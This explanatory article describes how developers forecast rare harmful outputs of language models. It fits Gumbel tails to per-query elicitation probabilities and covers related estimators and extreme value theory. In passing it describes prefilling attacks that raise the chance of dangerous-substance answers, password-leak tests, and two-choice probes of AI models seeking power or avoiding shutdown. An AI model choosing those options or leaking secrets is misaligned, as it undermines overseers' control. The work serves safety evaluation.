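# Forecasting the worst query in a language model deployment by fitting Gumbel tails to elicitation probabilities

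## Why a clean test set says little about a large deployment

Developers test a language model on thousands of inputs before release, but the public then sends it far more, so failures that never appeared in the test can appear in deployment. In February 2025, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, Mila and UC Berkeley proposed a method for forecasting such rare behaviors from the smaller test. They estimate how likely each test query (one input to the model) is to produce a given harmful output, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

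A developer would want such a forecast because a model can pass a test of 1,000 queries without a failure and still fail thousands of times in a large deployment. If the model's true failure rate is r, the probability of no failures in the test is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003, so at 95% confidence a clean test rules out only failure rates above roughly 0.3%. At that rate, a million queries would produce about 3,000 failures. The clean result is also compatible with a failure rate of zero.

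More testing lowers the upper bound on a model's failure rate only slowly. After m tests with no failures, the 95% bound is about 3/m, so a developer needs about three million clean tests to lower it to one in a million. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests models on question templates with varying names and numbers, reports an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million for the combinations of model and template that never failed. Even at 95% confidence, a bound that tight takes more than half a million clean runs for each combination.

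A model's failure rate can easily be low enough to produce no failures in a test set but high enough to produce many in a large deployment. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 sampled outputs from one version of a fine-tuned model. A model with that rate would pass a 1,000-output test with no failures about 92% of the time, but would fail about 80 times in a million deployment outputs.

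Large chatbots receive well over a million queries. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users as of September 29, 2026. Even at one query each, they would send 1.2 billion queries a week. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are sending 2.5 billion prompts a day* repeats a direct count of queries that Axios reported in July 2025. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 2,500 times a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that use on this scale can turn improbable events into eventual certainties. With r at one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after a million queries, 95% after three million and 99.995% after ten million.

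### Why one query can give different outputs

So far, "failure rate" has combined two sources of chance, which query arrives and which output the model gives. The second may surprise anyone who expects software to give the same answer to the same input.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws a token at random, giving a token with logit z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature setting. Raising T makes the probabilities more even. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and at T = 1 the one that begins a refusal has probability 0.99 and the one that begins a harmful answer has 0.01. The probability of the harmful start rises to about 9% at T = 2 and falls to about one in 10,000 at T = 0.5. At temperature 0, the software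 always takes the most likely token.

Asking a query once samples one response, and a refusal in that sample is weak evidence that the model will refuse the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes tests in which models received identical prompts repeatedly with fixed settings. Every model failed some of the time. In the calibration runs on Gemma-3N-E4B-it, a small open model from Google, the failure rate rose steadily with temperature, and low temperature did not bring it to zero.

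*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts such rates into an expected number of incidents by multiplying the average failure probability per prompt by the number of queries. In its comparison, which uses 90 prompts and 9,000 outputs per model, models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected incidents. Which model looks worse also depends on which failures the developer counts. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, produced gibberish in 6.10% of outputs and Gemma in essentially none, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of outputs, much more often than GPT-OSS.

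Those rates are high enough to measure by counting. A behavior with a probability of one in ten million per output would almost certainly not appear in 9,000 outputs, and repeating every prompt a hundred times would not change that.

### What near-misses reveal

A single output shows whether the model gave the dangerous recipe, but not how likely it was to do so. In an invented example, two models each pass a test of 1,000 queries, with one output per query. For the first model, no query has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the recipe. For the second, ten queries have chances between 0.1% and 1%, and the rest are as safe as the first model's. The second model would usually pass such a test, because those ten chances add up to less than 10%. But a million queries like those in its test would include about 10,000 with at least a 0.1% chance, which comes to ten or more expected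 failures, and some of the million would probably be worse than anything in the test. The central idea of the 2025 method is that the probabilities of near-misses carry information about the extremes, which a pass/fail record omits.

A developer can often measure how likely a model is to produce an unwanted output without waiting for it to appear. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If every token in a specific ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.3, the sentence has a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The developer can compute that number from the model's token probabilities, whereas sampling would take about 170,000 outputs on average to produce the sentence once. When many different wordings could express a behavior, this shortcut doesn't apply directly, and the developer has to sample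 repeatedly, which takes much more compute.

These probabilities span many orders of magnitude, so researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale, where the hundredfold increase from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ covers the same distance as the one from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². On a linear axis from 0 to 1, all three values would be almost indistinguishable from zero.

The survival function S gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a given level. Suppose that out of 1,000 queries, 100 have a probability above 10⁻⁶, ten are above 10⁻⁴ and one is above 10⁻². Then S is 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 at those levels. The tail quantile Q(n) is the inverse, the level that only one query in n exceeds, so here Q(1,000) is about 10⁻². The highest probability among n queries is usually near Q(n), so a forecast for a deployment of a million queries needs an estimate of Q(1,000,000). A test of 1,000 queries will probably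 not contain a probability that high.

In this toy example, the probability rises a hundredfold with each tenfold drop in the share. If that pattern continued, the one-in-10,000 query would have a probability of 1 and the one-in-100,000 query would have a probability of 100, which is impossible. Jones and colleagues avoid this by fitting their line to a rescaled probability that has no upper limit.

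Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the work, compares the procedure to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison is fair, and it also shows how the procedure can fail, since shallow readings would not reveal a cold spring at the bottom.

Both the 3/m bound and the extrapolation also require the queries to be independent draws from one distribution. That means the same process generates every query, in the test and in the deployment, and no query depends on the outcome of an earlier one. This assumption fails when an attacker rewrites a request after each refusal, or when a wave of users brings a new kind of task. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries between test and deployment, and left changes in the kind of query to later work.

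Their paper has ten authors and appears to have remained a preprint, since a 2026 post on a related estimation technique, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, still lists it as one. Other researchers have built on it directly. For example, Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyzes the errors of its forecasts.

### Wu and Hilton's earlier problem

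The closest earlier work came from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) study what they call low probability estimation. They start with a model and an exact description of how its inputs arise, and estimate the probability that the output has some property when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. They posted the paper in October 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025.

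They studied transformers with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards. They defined eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, or "He screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation, and drew every token of an input independently of the others. For a chosen token, they asked how often a random input makes it the model's most likely next token.

The ground-truth probabilities came from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. The test used 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the rarest of these appeared only about four times. The estimation methods were then limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs, in which plain sampling would usually find no occurrences of the token.

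Importance sampling, one of the two families of methods Wu and Hilton compared, draws inputs from a distribution that favors the rare output and then corrects for the bias. If the new distribution makes some input 1,000 times likelier than the original did, a hit on that input counts as one thousandth of a hit. One version adjusts each token position separately, using the model's gradients as a guide to which tokens push the output toward the target. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

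Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and uses the tail to estimate the probability of the rare event, without searching for examples of it. The simple version, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures how far the target token's logit falls below the top logit and fits a normal distribution to that gap. The more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones.

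"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the two. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Penalizing underestimates more makes sense if the main concern is missing a danger. Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving the same constant answer for every token.

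Importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the behavior, a weakness that these experiments did not expose. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. The same post also describes single tokens at temperature 0 as unrealistic targets, since a developer worried about one token could filter it out.

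In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* revisited this setup. It attributes a tendency to overestimate rare events to the pairing step in Quadratic Logit Decomposition, because uncorrelated parts in language models often aren't independent. Its own estimator breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six successive one-in-ten steps give a probability of one in a million.

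Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate one number, the share of inputs that produce the token at temperature 0, where each input either does or doesn't. Importance sampling needs an input distribution with a known formula, because the correction depends on how likely each input was. Jones and colleagues instead start from a collection of queries with no such formula, give each query its own elicitation probability, and ask how the highest probability grows as the collection gets larger. Their method needs neither gradients nor internal activations, so they could run it on production models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

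The method of Jones and colleagues is closest in approach to Gaussian Logit Difference, the weakest of the four estimators. Both fit a curve to ordinary samples and use it to estimate the tail. But Gaussian Logit Difference fits a normal distribution to all the samples, most of which are far from the event of interest, while Jones and colleagues fit only the top ten.

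## The probability that one query produces the behavior

The forecast starts from one number for each query, its elicitation probability, which is the chance that one output sampled in response shows the target behavior. Write P(o | x) for the probability that the model gives output o to query x, and let B(o) be 1 if that output shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The elicitation probability is then

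p(x) = Σ P(o | x) · B(o),

where the sum runs over every output the model could give. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering a dangerous request in one wording and a 1% chance of answering it in another, and refuses otherwise. Then p is 0.03.

The probability p depends on the exact text of the query, the model, the temperature and the test B. At temperature 0 the model has only one possible output for a query, so p is either 0 or 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary paraphrases of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

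Nobody can compute the full sum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible outputs of ten tokens. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic therefore used four approximations.

| Measure | Number recorded for each query | Work per query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed sentence | Probability of one particular harmful sentence | One forward pass |
| Key word | Probability of one revealing word, given the query and the start of that sentence | One forward pass |
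| Two-choice question | Probability of the letter that marks the misaligned option | One forward pass |
| Sampled outputs | Share of sampled outputs that contain the key word | 100 or 500 complete outputs |

A forward pass is a single run of the model over a text, and it gives the probability of every token in that text. Sampling is far slower because the model has to write each output token by token. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances to check their forecasts against large simulated deployments. Taking 100 samples per query would have meant generating 190 million outputs. For most experiments, they instead used measures that take one forward pass.

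### One fixed sentence

For each substance, Jones and colleagues wrote one sentence containing a piece of harmful information, such as an ingredient or a laboratory technique. They then computed the probability that the model would reply with exactly that sentence, which is the product of the sentence's token probabilities. One forward pass over the query and the sentence gives all of these probabilities, so the result has no sampling error, even when it is as small as 10⁻²⁰.

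The fixed sentence's probability is only one term in the sum that defines p, so it is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. It excludes replies that name the same ingredients in the opposite order, open with "Sure", or describe a different method that also works. Longer sentences also tend to score lower because their probability is a product of more factors. The measure assumes only that the user sends the query.

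The chosen sentence's share of the total probability of harmful answers probably varies from query to query, so the lower bound may rank queries incorrectly. For example, a request for a scene in a novel might make a harmful answer more likely but a sentence in textbook style less likely, and the fixed-sentence measure would then fall even though the risk had risen. If the share were always a thousandth, the bound would understate every query's risk but still rank the queries correctly.

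Angell and colleagues criticize the 2025 work for relying on "hand-crafted proxies" of this kind. Most of its experiments do rely on them, but Jones and colleagues also sampled complete outputs in a smaller set.

### A key word after a prepared opening

Each target sentence contains one word that carries most of the useful information. The key-word measure is the probability of that word given the query and the part of the sentence before it. Computing it also takes one forward pass. The result is usually much higher because it leaves out the probability that the model would begin the sentence.

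In a hypothetical example, a model that normally refuses has a one-in-100,000 chance of writing the opening of the sentence. Given that opening, it has a 60% chance of writing the key word, and then a 20% chance of finishing the sentence exactly. The fixed-sentence measure is 10⁻⁵ × 0.6 × 0.2, or about one in a million. The key-word measure is 0.6.

The higher number applies to a user who can write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue from there, which developers call prefilling. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can do this, and some developer interfaces allow it, but an ordinary chat window does not. The user also has to know what to write, but in nearly all of the 19 sentences, the words before the key word do little more than restate the question, so a user could supply them without knowing the answer. Jones and colleagues also removed every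 query that contained the key word, since an attacker who knew it would have less to gain.

The sentence probabilities were very small, so the forecasts of how many queries would exceed a high threshold, such as 0.5, used the key-word measure. These forecasts therefore apply to an attacker who can prefill the model's reply. For anyone else, a key-word probability of 0.5 does not mean that half of the replies would be harmful.

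Other one-pass measures avoid prefilling by using only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses a game in which the model must keep a password secret, and measures the probability that the reply begins with the password. On real user prompts marked as toxic, it measures the probability that the reply begins with any word from a list of offensive words. A list lets a single pass cover many possible outputs, but the measure misses replies in which the offensive word comes later.

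That restriction can hide a large share of failures. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer continuations from a four-billion-parameter model they had not yet trained themselves, and it leaked the password in 388. In 170 of those, or 44%, the password appeared only after the first token.

### One of two options

To study misaligned choices, Jones and colleagues asked questions that offer two actions, one of them misaligned, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They kept the question fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a particular application. The input includes the start of the model's reply, up to the point where the letter of an option should come next. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model then produces the letter of the misaligned option.

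Each answer is a single letter, so rewording is not a problem here. If the two letters share nearly all the probability, a value above 0.5 also means that the model picks the misaligned option at temperature 0. But the format rules out much of what a model could do in practice, such as refusing, asking a question or proposing a third option. A preference for one letter regardless of the options would also change the result.

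The system prompts describe assistants for fields such as sales and medicine, and any developer might write something similar, so the measure doesn't require a hostile user. It assumes that a forced choice between two letters predicts what the model would do when it can act freely, but Jones and colleagues caution that the choice might not predict this.

All the one-pass measures become harder to use with models that reason before they answer. The probability of a final answer a is then an average over every chain of reasoning r that the model might write first:

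P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r).

One forward pass covers only one chain of reasoning. Schwarzer and Niekum avoided this problem by turning off thinking mode in Qwen3, the model family they trained, but a developer who did the same for a model deployed with reasoning on would be measuring a different system from the deployed one. Sampling still works with reasoning on, because each sample includes its own reasoning. Angell and colleagues tested only models without a reasoning stage, but they describe an extension that tests only the final answer for harm.

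### Sampling complete outputs

The most direct way to measure this probability is to send the same query many times and count how often the behavior appears. Jones and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and counted an output as harmful if it contained the key word. They included only substances for which no query in a small trial had reached a probability of 0.5, and they used 10,000 queries. At 100 outputs per query, that many queries require a million outputs.

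This measure counts answers in any wording that contains the key word, and it covers any user who can send a message because it doesn't require prefilling. The choice of key word can still cause errors in both directions. The measure misses correct answers that use a synonym, and it wrongly counts refusals that name a hazardous ingredient to warn about it and confused answers that put the right word in the wrong place. Several of the 19 key words are also common English words that could appear in a harmless reply.

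Angell and colleagues replace the key word with a judge, a language model trained to grade how much an answer would help someone carry out a harmful request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful if its grade was at least 0.75 out of 1. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once at temperature 0, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

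Some of that increase could come from mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear to produce a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts. The Olmo result suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that. Even if every flag on Olmo were a mistake, and the mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, the error rate would be about one output in 50,000. Mistakes at that rate would explain only a small part of the Llama result, although the judge might make more of them on another model's style of refusal. No test can measure an elicitation probability well below its own false-positive rate.

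### The sampling floor

The number of samples sets another lower limit. If h of k sampled outputs show the behavior, the estimate of p is h/k, so the smallest estimate above zero is 1/k, or 0.01 with 100 samples. A query with a true probability of 0.001 has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of producing no harmful outputs in 100 samples.

| Samples per query | Smallest estimate above zero | Chance of an estimate of zero when p = 0.001 |
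| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 500 | 0.002 | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.0003 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005% |

Even a non-zero count can give an imprecise estimate. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of samples needed for a single query at around a million when the event's probability is near 10⁻⁵.

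These limits matter because the forecast needs ten high values to fit its line and takes the logarithm of each. Zero has no logarithm, so a query with an estimate of zero can't go on the plot. Replacing each zero with a small number would not solve this if zeros were among the top ten, because the slope would then depend on the number chosen. Jones and colleagues also compared their method with one that fits a normal distribution to the scores of all queries, not only the highest. They couldn't make that comparison on the sampled data because too many of the probabilities were too small for sampling to detect.

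Ten estimates above zero are not always enough for a reliable forecast. Suppose that 1,000 queries all have the same true probability, 0.001, and a developer samples each one 100 times. On average, about 905 will show no harmful outputs, 91 will show one and four or five will show two. The ten highest estimates might then be four of 0.02 and six of 0.01, with the differences due only to sampling noise. A line fitted to the ten values, with the rescaling that Jones and colleagues use, would forecast a probability of about 15% for the worst of 100,000 queries, when the true figure is 0.1%. Real queries differ in risk, so this is an extreme case, but the same noise affects any top ten with only one or two harmful outputs per query.

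When fewer than ten queries for a substance had a non-zero estimate after 100 samples, Jones and colleagues took 500 samples per query. This lowers the smallest possible non-zero estimate to 0.002 but takes five times as much compute. They also proposed early stopping but left it for later work. Since the forecast uses only the highest estimates, a developer could stop sampling queries that seem unlikely to be among them and use the remaining samples on the others.

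In the example with 1,000 identical queries, about 95 would show at least one harmful output in the first 100 samples. Taking 1,000 fresh samples from each of those would bring the total to about 195,000 outputs, compared with 1.1 million for doing the same with every query. The new estimates would mostly fall near 0.001, so much of the false range would disappear. But stopping early can discard a query that matters, since one with a true probability of 0.005 has a 61% chance of producing no harmful output in its first 100 samples. A developer could reduce that risk with a larger first round or with the other suggested remedy, importance sampling, applied here to outputs rather than inputs.

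## From the ten highest scores to a forecast

Once a developer has measured an elicitation probability for each of the m queries in the evaluation set, the forecast is a short calculation. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic call it the Gumbel-tail method, after a probability distribution that describes maxima. It uses the m probabilities and the deployment size n to estimate the threshold that only one in n queries has an elicitation probability above.

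1. Convert each elicitation probability p to an elicitation score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and keep the top ten.
3. Give the i-th highest score a survival estimate of i/m, since i of the m queries score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten points by ordinary least squares, which makes the squared errors in ln S as small as possible in total.
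5. Find the score where the line reaches a survival of 1/n. This is the tail quantile, Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert that score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Substituting S = 1/n into the line gives −ln n = aQ(n) + b, which rearranges to the formula in step 5. The formula in the 2025 paper has the wrong sign on b, although the line printed above it is correct. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version. In the worked example below, the wrong sign would turn an observed probability of 0.1% into a forecast of 97%. An error that large would have been obvious in the comparisons with real data, so it is presumably only a misprint.

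### What the two logarithms do

The rescaling removes a probability's upper limit of 1. It first converts p to −ln p, which runs from zero (certain) to infinity (impossible). Taking the logarithm again and reversing the sign gives the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.

| Elicitation probability p | Elicitation score ψ |
| --- | --- |
| 10⁻²⁰ | −3.83 |
| 10⁻⁶ | −2.63 |
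| 0.0001 | −2.22 |
| 0.01 | −1.53 |
| 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, however far the line extends.

The scale squeezes very small probabilities together. The fourteen orders of magnitude from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁶ take up 1.2 units, about half the distance between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99. An error of 0.1 in the score therefore changes a probability of 0.01 by a factor of about 1.5, but a probability of 10⁻²⁰ by a factor of about 80. Forecasts for exact harmful sentences, whose probabilities are often tiny, can be wrong by a large factor even when the line fits well.

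### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The numbers are invented, and the table shows five of the ten scores.

| Rank i | p | −ln p | ψ | i/m | ln(i/m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00100 | 6.91 | −1.933 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 0.00054 | 7.53 | −2.019 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| 3 | 0.00036 | 7.92 | −2.070 | 0.003 | −5.81 |
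| 5 | 0.00021 | 8.45 | −2.134 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| 10 | 0.00010 | 9.21 | −2.220 | 0.010 | −4.61 |

The one-in-100 query has a probability of 0.0001 and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of 0.001. Between them, ψ rises by 0.288 while ln S falls by 2.303, so the slope a is −2.303/0.288, or about −8.0. Substituting either point into the line gives a b of about −22.4.

For a deployment of 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.5 and Q(n) is about −1.36, which converts back to a probability of about 0.021. A shortcut is to multiply −ln p by 0.75 for each tenfold rise in n, because each rise adds 0.288 to the score. Starting from 6.91 at 1,000 queries, −ln p falls to 5.18 at 10,000, 3.89 at 100,000 and 2.91 at a million. The forecast probabilities for these three sizes are about 0.0056, 0.021 and 0.054, respectively.

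The growth slows as the probability rises. The first tenfold increase in queries, from 100 to 1,000, multiplies the probability by ten, and the next three multiply it by 5.6, 3.7 and 2.6. If the line still held, the forecast would reach 0.5 only at about 100 billion queries.

Anthropic's summary of the work describes the pattern as a power law, meaning that one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another. Here, −ln p rather than p is proportional to a power of n, and the exponent is always 1/a, where a is the slope. In the example, −ln p is about 16.4 × n^(−0.125), so it falls by 25% with each tenfold rise in n. With a slope of −4, the exponent would be −0.25 and −ln p would fall by 44%.

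### How much depends on ten points

The ten survival estimates span a factor of ten, from 10/m to 1/m. A forecast for a deployment a thousand times larger than the test extends the line over three more factors of ten, so most of the line lies beyond the data.

Small changes in the top scores can therefore change the forecast a lot. Suppose the riskiest query in the example had a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.001, with the other nine unchanged. Least squares would then give a slope of about −5.2, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 0.021 to about 0.08. A second evaluation set from the same source could easily differ by that much. Jones and colleagues list this sensitivity among the method's limitations.

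Fitting the line to more than ten points would make it steadier but would also include lower scores, which may follow a different pattern. The top ten are the highest 1% of scores when m = 1,000 but the highest 10% when m = 100, in which case the tenth may not be in the tail. Jones and colleagues conjecture that this is why their forecasts improve with a larger evaluation set.

On average, a fraction 1/(m + 1) of all possible queries would score above the highest of m scores, slightly less than 1/m. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore estimate the survival probability at the i-th highest score as i/(m + 1) instead of i/m. This shifts the intercept by about 1/m and doesn't change the slope, so with 1,000 queries it makes almost no difference.

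Another standard formula, (i − 0.5)/m, has a larger effect because it halves the survival estimate for the highest score but barely changes the estimate for the tenth. It would make the slope in the example about −10 and roughly halve the forecast for 100,000 queries, to 0.010. Schwarzer and Niekum consider the choice of formula unlikely to dominate the forecast error. A factor of two is modest compared with the effect of replacing the top query, but it comes from a choice unrelated to the model's behavior.

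### Why a straight line

The argument for using a line starts with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. Its best-known result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which describes maxima. In *Forecasting extreme outcomes* (2023), AidanGoth compares it to the central limit theorem, which describes averages.

If we draw n values independently from one distribution, record the largest, and repeat this many times, the recorded maxima have their own distribution, which moves upward as n grows. For each n, we can shift and rescale this distribution to keep its location and spread roughly constant. If it then settles into a fixed shape as n increases, that shape must belong to one of three families, whatever distribution the values came from, by the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the distribution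 of the maxima will settle.

The tail of the original distribution determines the family, as *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics* (2026) explains. If the tail has no upper limit and falls faster than any power of x, as in exponential and normal distributions, the maxima approach a Gumbel distribution. If the tail falls only as a power of x, very large values are more common and the maxima approach a Fréchet distribution. If the values have a hard upper limit, the maxima usually approach a Weibull distribution.

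Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. The cumulative distribution function of a Gumbel distribution, which gives the probability of a value no greater than x, is

F(x) = exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β sets the spread. Write ε for e^(−(x − μ)/β). Survival is then 1 − e^(−ε). High in the tail, ε is small and 1 − e^(−ε) is very close to ε, so

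ln S(x) ≈ ln ε = −x/β + μ/β.

This is a straight line with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β. The approximation is good well before the extreme tail, with an error in ln S of about 0.05 for the top 10% of values and about 0.005 for the top 1%. The invented test corresponds to β = 0.125 and μ = −2.8.

The scores themselves don't have to follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as the highest score in a block of N queries roughly does. When x is high enough, two queries in the same block rarely both exceed it, so the chance that the block's maximum exceeds x is close to N · S(x). The log survival of a single query is therefore approximately the log survival of the block maximum minus the constant ln N, so if the block maximum's log survival is a straight line in the tail, the single query's is too.

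A straight line also means that high-scoring queries become rarer by the same factor with each equal increase in score. In the example, one in ten of the queries above any high score exceeds that score by at least 0.288, and one in ten of those exceeds it by at least another 0.288.

### The comparison with scaling laws

The theorem allows three families, so Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting the Gumbel one. Their argument draws on the scaling laws of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. A model's loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens it has to predict, and researchers have found that this loss falls roughly as a power law in the amount of computation or data.

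For a fixed harmful sentence, −ln p is the model's loss on that sentence. Trying n queries and keeping the one with the highest p is a crude way to minimize this loss, so each extra query resembles an extra step of optimization. If the same kind of power law applies, then

−ln(−ln(highest p among n queries)) ≈ c · ln n + d

for some constants c and d. The score of the worst query therefore rises in a straight line with ln n, as the forecast requires.

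The analogy is weak because each training step builds on the previous ones, whereas one random query doesn't improve the next. The rate at which random search finds better queries depends entirely on the tail of the score distribution, and the argument is supposed to establish the shape of that tail. The comparison also fits the fixed-sentence measure better than the share of sampled outputs that contain a key word, because that share is not the model's loss on any particular text. Jones and colleagues present the argument as intuition and describe the Gumbel assumption as much more general.

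### When a Gumbel tail is not straight

The theorem lets the shift and the scale change with n, but the forecast uses one slope for every n. A distribution can therefore belong to the Gumbel family even if its log-survival curve bends throughout the range a developer cares about.

The normal distribution is the standard example. Far from the mean, its log survival falls roughly as −x²/2, where x is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, so the curve gets steeper as x increases. If the elicitation scores in the example were normal, with a mean of −3.10 and a standard deviation of 0.377, the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 queries would have the same probabilities as before, but a line through those two points would overestimate the risk further out.

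| Queries n | Forecast from the line | True value if scores are normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0043 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.025 |

The average slope of the true curve is −8.0 between one in 100 and one in 1,000. It steepens to −12.5 between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

Other members of the Gumbel family have log-survival curves that bend the opposite way. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019) shows that any tail proportional to exp(−x^δ), with δ > 0, leads to the Gumbel limit. The log-survival curve is straight only when δ = 1. With δ = ½, the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values are 21 and 48. A line through them gives 127 at one in a million, which underestimates the true value of 191.

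Enlarging the test improves the Gumbel approximation only slowly. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) quotes Fisher and Tippett's description of the normal distribution's approach to its limit as one of "extreme slowness". Peter Hall later showed that the gap between the distribution of the maximum of n normal samples and the Gumbel distribution shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln n, and that no choice of shift and scale improves on this rate. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (2025) derives a more exact version of his result. Increasing the sample from a thousand to a million cuts the gap by only about half, because ln n doubles.

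*Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) explains that a distribution with an upper limit describes normal maxima better than a Gumbel distribution at any finite sample size, and warns that slow convergence can bias extrapolations. One remedy is to estimate the tail's shape from the data instead of assuming it is Gumbel. That would let the forecast bend, but a third parameter estimated from ten points would probably be very noisy. Jones and colleagues leave testing the fit of each family to later work.

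The theorem alone also does not justify extrapolation. The Gumbel limit describes maxima near their typical size for a given n, whereas a forecast from a small test concerns values far above that size. Vivo (2015), in *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables*, finds that for normal variables the Gumbel limit alone does not determine the probability of such unusually large maxima.

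Schwarzer and Niekum therefore require more than membership in the Gumbel family. The log-survival curve itself must approach a straight line, as it does for exponential and gamma distributions but not for normal ones, and the evaluation set must be large enough to reach the straight part. A hard limit on the scores would violate the first condition. For example, if no query could raise the probability above 0.02, the scores would stop at −1.36, but the line in the example would still forecast 0.054 for a million queries. No theorem establishes whether elicitation scores meet these conditions, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts real data.

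### Worst-query risk

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries. In a test of harmful requests, it measures how likely the most effective request is to work. Jones and colleagues forecast it by converting Q(n) to a probability, which gives 0.021 for 100,000 queries in the example.

Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would usually be lower than the actual maximum. By definition, each query has a 1/n chance of exceeding Q(n). The chance that none of n independent queries exceeds it is (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. At least one query therefore exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out. The figure is 65% for ten queries and 63.4% for 100, so it barely depends on n.

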